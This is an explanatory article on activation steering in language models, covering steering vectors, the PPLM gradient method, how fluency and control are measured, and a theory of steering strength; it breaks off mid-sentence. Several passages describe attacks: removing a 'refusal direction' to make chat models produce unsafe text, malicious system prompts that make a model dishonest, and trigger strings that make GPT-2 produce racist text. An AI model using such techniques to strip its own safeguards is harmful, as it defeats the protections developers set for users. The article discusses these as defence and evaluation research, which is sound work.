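# Steering strength, fluency and resistance to attack in text generation controlled through a model's activations

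## What steering changes and what is being traded

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by changing its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. The model's weights, the parameters it acquired in training, stay the same. A developer can use steering to make text more cheerful, keep it on a topic, reduce toxic language or make a chatbot refuse more requests. A small change may have no visible effect, and a large one can leave the model repeating a single phrase. Steering can also make a model more or less resistant to people who try to get it to produce output that its developers meant to prevent.

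### How a transformer produces a token

Most current language models are transformers, and they write one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then the software draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's computation as a series of additions to one running vector per token.

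The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. That row is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in early steering work, the vector has 1,600 numbers. Each layer then makes two additions. Writing $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream of token $t$ after layer $\ell$:

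$$h_t^{\text{mid}} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attention}\big(h_{1}^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_{t}^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}\big(h_t^{\text{mid}}\big)$$

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. A normalisation step before each block rescales the vector to a roughly standard size, however large it has grown in the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

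Attention uses three further vectors per token, the query, key and value, which each layer computes from the residual stream. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes the query as representing the position that needs context, the key as a label on each token and the value as the content to collect. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. Each step reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens but not their queries, so the software stores only the keys and values, in what is called the KV cache. The model fills the cache for the whole prompt in a single pass and then extends it with every token it generates.

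After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits $y$ into probabilities:

$$p(z) = \frac{e^{y_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{y_{z'}}}$$

For instance, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 receive probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software samples the next token from this distribution, often after discarding the least likely tokens.

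### Where an intervention can enter

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) lists five places where a developer can change how a model generates text: the weights, the prompt, the token embeddings, the activations, and decoding, the step that picks a token from the probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on new examples, which produces a different model. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts instructions into the input, so it affects the activations only through how the model processes those words. In output reweighting, a rule or a second model raises the probabilities of some tokens after the network has computed them.

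Steering changes the activations directly, between one layer and the next. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape that fine-tuning reshapes. Prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path across the landscape. The paper counts reversibility among steering's advantages, since the original model is back as soon as the intervention stops. A conversation already under way is not fully restored, however, because later tokens can still draw on the text written under steering and the keys and values stored with it.

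Reweighting affects later steps only through the token it picks, whereas steering also leaves keys and values computed from the altered activation in the cache, in every layer above the intervention. Steering at one token can therefore affect the text many tokens later.

### From contrasting texts to a steering vector

Some earlier methods used gradient-based optimisation to find a useful change to the activations. Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, instead runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and takes the difference between their activations at one layer. While the model continues another prompt, the method multiplies this difference by a coefficient and adds it to the residual stream at the same layer. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. With a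 wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

One pair of prompts is a noisy basis, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. One letter stands for a behaviour, for example sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other for its opposite. With $a_L$ for the activation at layer $L$ on the answer letter, $p$ for the question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ for the two answers and $D$ for the set of pairs, the steering vector is

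$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D} \big[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

If each activation is the sum of a part due to the question, a part due to the behaviour, and noise, then the subtraction removes the question's part, which both texts share. Averaging keeps the difference in behaviour and reduces the noise by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of pairs. The answer letters also affect the activations, and this effect cancels only if the behaviour falls on "A" about as often as on "B". This matters because Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

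The texts need not come in pairs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, average the activations over one set of texts that show a concept and over another set that do not, and subtract the second mean from the first:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

For matched sets of equal size this is the same vector as before, because an average of differences equals a difference of averages. The negative set can express the opposite concept or consist of unrelated text. Steering then follows the rule that activation addition and contrastive activation addition introduced in this form:

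$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The steering strength is $\alpha$. Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per activation. If cheerful texts average (3, 1) and gloomy ones average (1, 1), the difference $v$ is (2, 0). When $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token's activation moves from (0, 4) to (1, 4). When $\alpha$ is 3, it moves to (6, 4), so its first number is twice the cheerful average. A negative $\alpha$ moves activations in the gloomy direction.

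Values of $\alpha$ from different studies are not comparable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses an $\alpha$ of 100 on Google's Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 on Meta's Llama-3-8B, both with a vector of length one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales the vector so that an $\alpha$ of 1 covers the gap between the two class averages. Studies also differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the prompt. Herbster and colleagues also test per-token interventions, which leave a token alone if its activation already lies on the desired side.

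The additive rule is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker version, in which the linear structure is approximate but common and stable enough for steering to work. They also warn that directions for different concepts overlap, so pushing activations along one can disturb another.

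### Sparse autoencoder features and the refusal direction

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone having to name a concept and collect texts for it, as a difference of means requires. It is a separate network that learns to encode an activation $x$ as a list of coefficients $z_j$, most of them zero, and to rebuild $x$ from that list. Each coefficient has its own direction $d_j$, and $x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$ apart from a constant term. These directions are the sparse autoencoder features, and researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. To steer with a feature, they add its direction to the residual stream or force its coefficient to a chosen value (clamping). According to Ostermann and colleagues, such features did worse at steering than differences of means in one benchmark comparison, although later work improved them by selecting features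 more carefully.

Chat models learn during training to refuse certain requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced this behaviour to one difference-of-means vector per model. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless instructions. Removing it, which requires access to the model's activations, reduced refusals of harmful instructions and elicited unsafe text.

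Later work has cast doubt on the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, for missing information and for tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that can mediate refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from a direction for refusing it. "The refusal direction" is still a convenient name for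 a direction that can raise or lower refusal, but the fact that it can do so is weak evidence that refusal has one mechanism.

### Control, fluency and attack success

Control is how often the wanted property appears in the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and reported the share in which a second model detected the concept. Fluency is how natural, grammatical and non-repetitive the text is. The two soon conflict. Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of multipliers because human readers and GPT-4 both judged that larger ones degraded the text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the same pattern on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba: more strength tended to raise the concept score, but past a certain range fluency and instruction following fell. The combined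 score, a harmonic mean, peaked at moderate strength. One low component pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary mean of 1.5 and a harmonic mean of 1.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the output the attacker wanted. It depends on which attempts are tested, and a fixed set of prompts can understate the danger from adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts in response to the defence. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate is also hard to interpret without the rate of false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests.

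Fluency is the hardest of the three to pin down, and studies measure it in several ways. The most common is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, which some studies report directly. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, but not always better text, since text that repeats itself is also predictable. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compute perplexity with an outside model because steering may have distorted the probabilities of the model under test.

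They also use the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" has three different words out of six, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio detects repetition and can be computed without a model.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

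Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common in a model's normal output, and steering raises nouns to 90% of the two. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the steered distribution from the normal one is about 0.37. The divergence of the normal distribution from the steered one is about 0.51, so the order matters. Macocco and colleagues apply the measure to parts of speech this way, and it works equally well on next-token probabilities.

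Finally, a second language model can rate the output. Macocco and colleagues used one to score concept presence, fluency and instruction following separately, each from 0 to 2. One steered output kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is plainly about carrots but scored very low on fluency. Other studies use scales of 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, so their scores can't be compared directly.

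A judge model is more reliable for some qualities than for others. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 outputs themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their agreement with the judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for concept presence, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports weaker agreement, with a rank correlation between human and model ratings of 0.55 for concept presence and only 0.19 for fluency. Many of those outputs had reached the top of the fluency scale, so their scores varied little. A judge can probably tell broken text from sound text, but small differences in its fluency scores deserve little weight.

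### Two questions about attacks

Herbster and colleagues, for instance, test whether steering can defend a model against attacks. They give the model a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that makes it dishonest or dismissive. They then steer it towards honesty or compassion, using only settings that keep at least 90% of its normal coherence, and check how much of its normal behaviour returns. The relevant comparison is between the attacked model with and without steering.

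Steering for an ordinary purpose, such as tone or topic, may also make a model easier to attack. Testing this means running the same attacks on the steered and unsteered models and comparing how often they succeed. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues for the finding that conventional steering can compromise behaviours it was not aimed at, and Ostermann and colleagues list the interaction between steering and safety training as poorly understood. Evidence that steering can defend against attacks would not settle the question, because a vector built to resist attacks and one built to change tone may move the activations in quite different directions. The harm is also easy to miss, because a developer who checks only that the tone is right and the text reads well does not measure how often attacks succeed.

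## Gradient steering at every token: Plug and Play Language Models

A steering vector stays the same for the whole text. An older approach computes a new change to the activations at every token, choosing a small change that would raise the text's score for some property. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach with GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. The method is slow and the model is tiny by current standards, but the method is still useful to study because it treats control and fluency as two competing terms of one calculation, and because other researchers have tested it often enough to show where it fails.

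The user "plugs in" an attribute model, a small scorer that estimates how likely a text is to have the wanted property. With $x$ for the text and $a$ for the property, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(a \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The attribute model supplies $p(a \mid x)$ and GPT-2 supplies $p(x)$. For the product of the two to be high, a text must, for example, be about science and also be something GPT-2 would plausibly produce. Sampling exactly from this product would require scoring every possible text, so the method follows gradients instead. The gradient of a score lists, for each number in the activations, how fast the score would change if that number increased slightly.

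### One cycle for each token

The simplest attribute model is a list of words. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_i p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

If the science words have a combined probability of 0.02, the score is about −3.9. At 0.2 it is about −1.6.

For properties that no word list captures, such as sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on labelled film reviews. It has roughly a thousand parameters per attribute and takes as input the average of GPT-2's output vectors over the text. The classifier has to score the next token before it is sampled, because a gradient cannot pass through random sampling. The method therefore feeds GPT-2 the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings and scores the result.

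Generation then runs in a cycle:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and the attribute model scores the outcome.
2. The software computes the gradient of the score with respect to the stored keys and values, and shifts them a short way along it.
3. It repeats the first two steps with the shifted keys and values, for three to ten rounds in all.
4. GPT-2 recomputes the next-token distribution from the shifted keys and values.
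5. The software samples a token, appends it to the text and begins the cycle again.

The method changes only the keys and values because earlier tokens can influence later ones through nothing else. Dathathri and colleagues describe the shifts as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". Writing $H$ for the stored keys and values and $\Delta H$ for the shift, which starts at zero, each round applies

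$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size $\alpha$ acts as the steering strength. The denominator is the length of the gradient raised to a power $\gamma$, calculated separately for each layer. When $\gamma$ is 1, every step has length $\alpha$, however steep the score is. For example, with a step size of 0.02, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, both produce a shift of (0.012, 0.016).

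A push of constant length is a drawback for word lists. A science word only needs to appear somewhere in the passage, but the push is just as strong where none would fit. Dathathri and colleagues therefore divided by the largest gradient length seen so far in the text, which makes the push weaker at unsuitable positions. They also changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, so each token's entry changes at most five times. Both adjustments improved the results for word lists.

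### Keeping the text probable

If the method only raised the attribute score, it would soon produce what Dathathri and colleagues call fooling examples. A classifier trained on film reviews gives sensible scores to text that resembles film reviews. But gradient ascent searches for any activations that raise the score, and many of these are far from the ones fluent text produces. The classifier may then rate gibberish as almost certainly positive. Researchers had already seen the same failure in image recognition, where classifiers confidently label optimised patterns that look like noise to people.

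Two parts of the method keep the text close to ordinary GPT-2 output. The first is a penalty inside the optimisation, which affects the keys and values and equals 0.01 times the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions. The penalty has no gradient in the first round, when the two distributions are identical, so it takes effect only from the second. The word-list experiments use three rounds per token, so it influences two of them.

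The second part, geometric-mean fusion, acts after the optimisation and leaves the keys and values alone. With $p$ for the unsteered distribution, $\tilde p$ for the steered one and $w$ for the fusion weight, the software samples from

$$p_{\text{fused}}(z) = \frac{\tilde p(z)^{\,w}\; p(z)^{\,1-w}}{\sum_{z'} \tilde p(z')^{\,w}\; p(z')^{\,1-w}}$$

A weight of 1 gives the steered distribution and a weight of 0 the unsteered one. Dathathri and colleagues found that weights of 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and only three continuations are possible:

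| Next token | Unsteered | Steered | Fused, $w$ = 0.9 | Fused, $w$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| plant | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| experiment | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

For "experiment", a weight of 0.9 gives $0.70^{0.9} \times 0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.458$. The other two tokens come to 0.120 and 0.214, and dividing 0.458 by the total of 0.791 gives a probability of 0.58. Fusion makes the odd word less likely but doesn't remove it, and the effect is fairly mild even in extreme cases. If GPT-2 had given "experiment" a probability of one in a million (and "plant" 0.40), a weight of 0.9 would still leave it at about 0.35. Fusion at these weights therefore cannot repair a text once the optimisation has gone badly wrong.

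Dathathri and colleagues also filtered finished texts. They generated ten at a time, discarded the repetitive ones and kept those that scored best on the target attribute.

### Control gained and fluency lost

Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions to separate the effects of steering and filtering. Nine annotators judged whether each text had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5, without knowing which version had produced it.

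| Version | On topic | Fluency, topic task | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of several samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, steering accounted for nearly all of the increase in on-topic text and lowered fluency by about a fifth of a point. Choosing among unsteered samples helped little because few of them were on topic. Success varied a lot by topic. With steering and selection, 69% of texts meant to be about politics were on topic, compared with only 27% of those meant to be about the military.

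The method did less well at controlling sentiment. Steering a single sample lowered the human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79. Perplexity did not reflect this drop, as it was 42.1 without steering and 41.8 with it. Picking the best unsteered sample gave slightly better control with no loss of fluency. Combining steering and selection achieved control that neither could achieve alone.

The two tasks used different settings, which may explain part of the gap. For sentiment, the step size was 0.03 instead of 0.01, each token had ten rounds instead of three, and the method altered the keys and values of the whole text, so the early entries kept changing as long as the text continued. These settings and the attribute model all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

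Steered text can fail suddenly as the step size grows. In one series of samples on the prompt "The potato", steered towards science, the text became more scientific and stayed readable as the step size rose from 0.0001 to 0.04. At 0.05 it broke down after the first sentence into repetitions of the word "experiment", and at 0.1 it did so within the first sentence. Other samples on the same prompt and topic collapsed at 0.03. Dathathri and colleagues fixed these by steering only the first 20 tokens and letting GPT-2 generate the rest unsteered.

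### The 2022 re-examination

*PPLM Revisited*, a 2022 post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested how much these results depend on the settings. The researchers drew 400 random combinations of step size, KL weight, fusion weight and the number of tokens to steer before stopping. They tried each combination on 31 pairings of a prompt with a word list and generated five 20-token texts per pairing, about 62,000 texts in total. They averaged perplexity and the share of distinct word sequences for each combination.

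Perplexity was lowest when all four values were high, including the step size, but wording was most varied when the fusion weight and the step size were low. Repetitive text also scores well on perplexity, so someone who tuned the method on perplexity alone would tend to choose settings that produce repetition.

The sweep's averages show the direction of each setting's effect, but not how much results vary between prompts. The sweep also did not score whether the texts were on topic, though smaller experiments in the same post give some evidence on that. When the researchers ran the original code on "The potato" with the military word list, only one of three texts contained a military word, and it read more like a recipe. After they raised the step size and the KL weight, all the texts contained military words but had no real connection to potatoes.

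The prompt often mattered more than the steering. A list of 50 machine-learning terms, used without a prompt, did not produce text about machine learning. One opening sentence about a model trained on a dataset did so with no steering at all. Part of the reason lies in the scoring formula. Differentiating the logarithm of a sum gives

$$\nabla \log \sum_i p(w_i) = \sum_i \frac{p(w_i)}{\sum_j p(w_j)}\,\nabla \log p(w_i)$$

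so each word pulls on the activations in proportion to its share of the list's current probability. If "sport" has a probability of 0.009 and "classify" 0.001, then "sport" has 90% of the pull. The researchers tested a list with "sport" and three technical words, and most of the output was indeed about sport. Giving the rarer words extra weight in the sum brought the text closer to technical subjects.

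Plug and Play Language Models also includes a mild case of a fooling example, with steering towards a list of common English words, all in lower case. At a step size of 0.08 the text looked normal. At 0.2 it satisfied the score but began sentences with lower-case letters, because the score counted only the lower-case words on the list and did not cover the rules of capitalisation.

These results point to a weakness in optimising separately at each token. Each short optimisation runs for a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the text already has the property. It also affects the next one, because the new token joins the context and the shifted keys and values stay in the cache. Once "experiment" has appeared twice, a third occurrence is more likely even without steering, and the gradient makes it more likely still. An error can therefore grow as the text continues, which would explain why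 stopping after 20 tokens helps.

The right step size also varies. Dathathri and colleagues had to double or triple it for unlikely pairings such as potatoes and religion. On their code page, they warn that the best settings for the released models differ from the published ones by roughly a factor of five. For repetitive output, they advise a smaller step size, a larger KL weight, a smaller fusion weight or an earlier stop. Vectors trained in advance avoid this feedback because they do not depend on the text being written, though they can be unstable in other ways.

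Newer models are similarly sensitive to step size. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) steered three chat models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with the gradient of a small non-linear classifier, this time on the residual stream. Taking more small steps improved control, but taking several large ones degraded the output. When they used several steps, they shrank each successive step to keep the optimisation stable. For their main comparison, they took a single step and searched for its size separately for each combination of target properties. Each search halved the range twelve times and kept the largest step whose output a judge model still rated as coherent. In that comparison, the method matched or beat contrastive activation addition throughout, so gradient steering can still be worthwhile when the step size is well calibrated.

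### Toxicity under fixed triggers

Dathathri and colleagues also used the method to defend against trigger strings. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues had found these short strings, optimised against GPT-2, which make the model produce racist text when placed at the start of its input. Dathathri and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on labelled online comments and steered against its gradient, with ten rounds per token and a step size of 0.02. They generated 50 texts for each of ten trigger strings, with and without steering, and four volunteers labelled the texts as toxic or not.

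Without steering, 318 of the 500 texts were toxic, an attack success rate of 63.6%. With steering, 23 were toxic, a rate of 4.6%. The rate fell for every trigger, from a range of 48–82% to a range of 2–12%. The drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The same steering reduced toxicity much less on ordinary prompts. Dathathri and colleagues tried three, each a single word naming an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity went from 10% to 6% on one, from 12% to 4% on another and from 8% to 10% on the third. With 50 samples per prompt, these are differences of one to four texts. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 50 would contain between 2 and 8 toxic texts about nine times out of ten. None of the three changes was statistically significant, and all of them, including the increase, may be due to chance.

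The trigger strings were also fixed. Wallace and colleagues' procedure had tuned them to the unsteered model, and nobody tuned new ones to the steered model. The 4.6% therefore measures resistance to ten known strings and is little evidence of resistance to an adaptive attack. Strings fitted so closely to one set of activations might stop working after almost any sizeable change to those activations, whether or not the change relates to toxicity. Steering equally strongly towards a neutral property would have tested this, but the experiment did not include that comparison. The reported results also left out the fluency of the detoxified texts.

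Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, obtained the same total, 23 toxic texts out of 500, on the same ten triggers without using gradients. They collected toxic text from GPT-2 itself and trained a small copy of the model on it. At each token their method, self-detoxification, takes the normal model's ten most likely candidates and favours those to which the toxic copy assigns low probability. The comparison is inexact, because Xu and colleagues ran no human evaluation, whereas the older figures came from volunteers' labels. Still, their method did about as well without changing the activations, so it is hard to credit the defence to activation steering in particular.

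The two methods gave different results on harder prompts. Xu and colleagues took the 5,000 most toxic prompts from a public collection and had GPT-2 Large continue them for up to 200 tokens. They measured average toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100, and diversity as the share of distinct words and word pairs.

| Method | Toxicity | Diversity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 49.17 | 61.74 | 0.043 |
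| Plug and Play | 46.02 | 18.83 | 0.330 |
| Self-detoxification | 26.09 | 80.57 | 0.061 |

Gradient steering barely lowered toxicity, made the text very repetitive, and took nearly eight times as long to compute. On these prompts, it also cut mentions of minority groups by about two thirds, while self-detoxification cut them by nearly half. Toxicity classifiers tend to associate such mentions with abuse, so steering away from toxicity can also steer text away from the groups that abuse often targets. Xu and colleagues don't report searching for the best settings for gradient steering, and because the method is sensitive to its settings, better tuning might have helped.

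Plug and Play also barely reduced toxicity in an independent test on harmless prompts. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 Large continue each prompt 25 times and recorded the most toxic continuation. Because Plug and Play needs so much computation, they ran it on 1,000 prompts instead of the full 10,000. The average worst-case toxicity went from 0.527 to 0.520, and perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6. The large drop in toxicity under trigger strings therefore did not carry over to either of the broader sets of prompts. Their own method, which adjusts the logits by the difference between a model trained on non-toxic comments and one trained on toxic comments, lowered toxicity to 0.314 at almost the same perplexity, 32.4. In their sentiment experiments, the perplexity of Plug and Play text was between 142 and 182, against 29 for plain GPT-2.

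### Gradient descent on sparse features

*Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2025) also follows a gradient during generation, but changes the activation, the target and the timing. The method acts on attention queries at one middle layer and optimises a sparse autoencoder's coefficients instead of the raw activations. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained a separate autoencoder for each attention head of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each autoencoder turns a query of 96 numbers into 512 coefficients, most of them inactive.

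The target is a prototype, the average list of coefficients over example texts of one class. Let $z$ be the coefficients for the current text and $c_k$ the prototype of class $k$. A follow-up, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, defines the probability of the target class $T$ as

$$P_T = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-c_T\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2}}$$

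and moves $z$ along the gradient of $\log P_T$. That gradient works out as

$$\nabla_z \log P_T = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P_k\,c_k\Big)$$

With two classes, the gradient reduces to $2(1-P_T)(c_T - c_{\text{other}})$. Its direction is a fixed difference of averages, much like an ordinary steering vector, and only its size depends on $P_T$. The factor in front falls from 1.8 at a target probability of 0.1 to 0.02 at 0.99, so the steps shrink as the text approaches the target, and the method stops once the gradient is small enough. In Plug and Play, normalisation can instead keep each step at full length until the rounds run out.

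The timing also differs, because the model first writes a complete draft and the method then optimises the coefficients for the prompt and draft together. It decodes the result back into queries, from which the model generates the steered text. No newly sampled token enters during the calculation, which removes the feedback that lets errors grow from one token to the next. The drawback is that steering can't begin until the model has written a full draft. Neither paper compares this schedule with a token-by-token version of the same method, so its contribution to stability is plausible but untested.

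In the 2025 experiments, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas tried to change feedback on students' C++ code from one level of thinking to another, for example from recalling facts to proposing something new. Steering the raw queries tended to mix several levels, while steering the sparse version came closer to the intended level. Jumping straight to the prototype reduced the variety of the output, so they preferred gradual steps. The same procedure on the residual stream either had no useful effect or garbled the text, producing strings such as "demonstr understandingareness".

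Changing a query alters only the weights a head uses to average the existing values, whereas changing the residual stream can move an activation anywhere. Plug and Play also changed the values, so it was not limited in this way. In the 2026 tests, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas found that a residual-stream intervention disturbed later layers 10 to 100 times as much as a query intervention. Query steering also achieved similar success on their tasks while shifting the next-token distribution much less, as measured by a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The tasks were feedback on code, path planning on a grid and truthful question answering, none of which involves an attacker.

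## How steering strength changes the next-token distribution

A fixed steering vector needs no optimisation during generation, so the developer's main remaining choice is the steering strength $\alpha$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) derived how $\alpha$ changes the next-token probabilities in a heavily simplified language model, then checked whether eleven real models behave the same way. Their central formula is short enough to work through by hand, and it explains why moderate steering brings out a concept while strong steering reduces the text to a few words.

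### A simplified model

The simplified model works like a lookup table. It stores one vector $h_j$ for each context (the text so far), and a single matrix $W$ turns that vector into logits. It has no attention, stack of layers or normalisation, and training can set each vector to any value. The justification is that large transformers are flexible enough to fit almost any training data, so a theory can ignore how they compute their vectors.

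The theory also makes three assumptions about the data and the training:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept. In the paper's example, the vocabulary is nine letters, and the concepts are lower case, upper case and Greek.
- Each context contains tokens of only one concept. The next token can belong to another, but a token is always more likely after a context of its own concept. The letter "e", for instance, is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".
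- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a small version to a loss of 1.3318, when the lowest possible loss was 1.3317.

The steering vector is a difference of means between $q$ contexts that show the concept (the set $P$) and $q$ contexts that do not (the set $N$). The effect on a token $z$ depends on one number, which the paper calls its log-odds:

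$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in P}\log p(z\mid c_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in N}\log p(z\mid c_i)$$

A token's $M$ is its average log-probability after texts with the target concept, minus its average log-probability after texts without the concept. A token with a probability of 0.02 after the first kind of text and 0.005 after the second has an $M$ of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Under the assumptions, $M$ is positive for every token of the target concept. For any other token, $M$ is negative if the token's own concept appears among the texts without the target concept, and zero otherwise.

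Because $W$ is linear, adding $\alpha v$ to the context's vector adds $\alpha$ times the difference in average logits. In a perfectly trained model, a logit is the token's log-probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, and the softmax cancels the constant. The steered probability is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Steering at strength $\alpha$ multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For the token with $M(z) = \log 4$, the multiplier is 4 at a strength of 1, 16 at a strength of 2 and 1,024 at a strength of 5.

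If the negative texts and the prompt all express the same opposite concept, steering at a strength of 1 produces exactly the next-token probabilities that would follow a text with the target concept. Higher strengths exaggerate the difference between the two concepts beyond anything in the training data.

### Why most tokens rise, peak and fall

Suppose a developer steers towards joy, and only four tokens can come next. Before steering, the probabilities $p(z)$ are 0.10 for "happy", 0.01 for "ecstatic", 0.60 for "the" and 0.29 for "table". Their values of $M(z)$ are 1, 2, 0 and −1, respectively. At a strength of $\alpha = 2$, the products $p(z)e^{\alpha M(z)}$ are 0.739, 0.546, 0.600 and 0.039, which add up to 1.924. Dividing 0.739 by 1.924 gives "happy" a new probability of 0.38.

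| $\alpha$ | happy | ecstatic | the | table | happy + ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.003 | <0.001 | 0.997 |

"Happy" becomes almost four times as likely and then drops below its starting point, although it is a joyful word and the steering is towards joy. The reason is that probabilities have to sum to one, so tokens compete. Differentiating the formula gives

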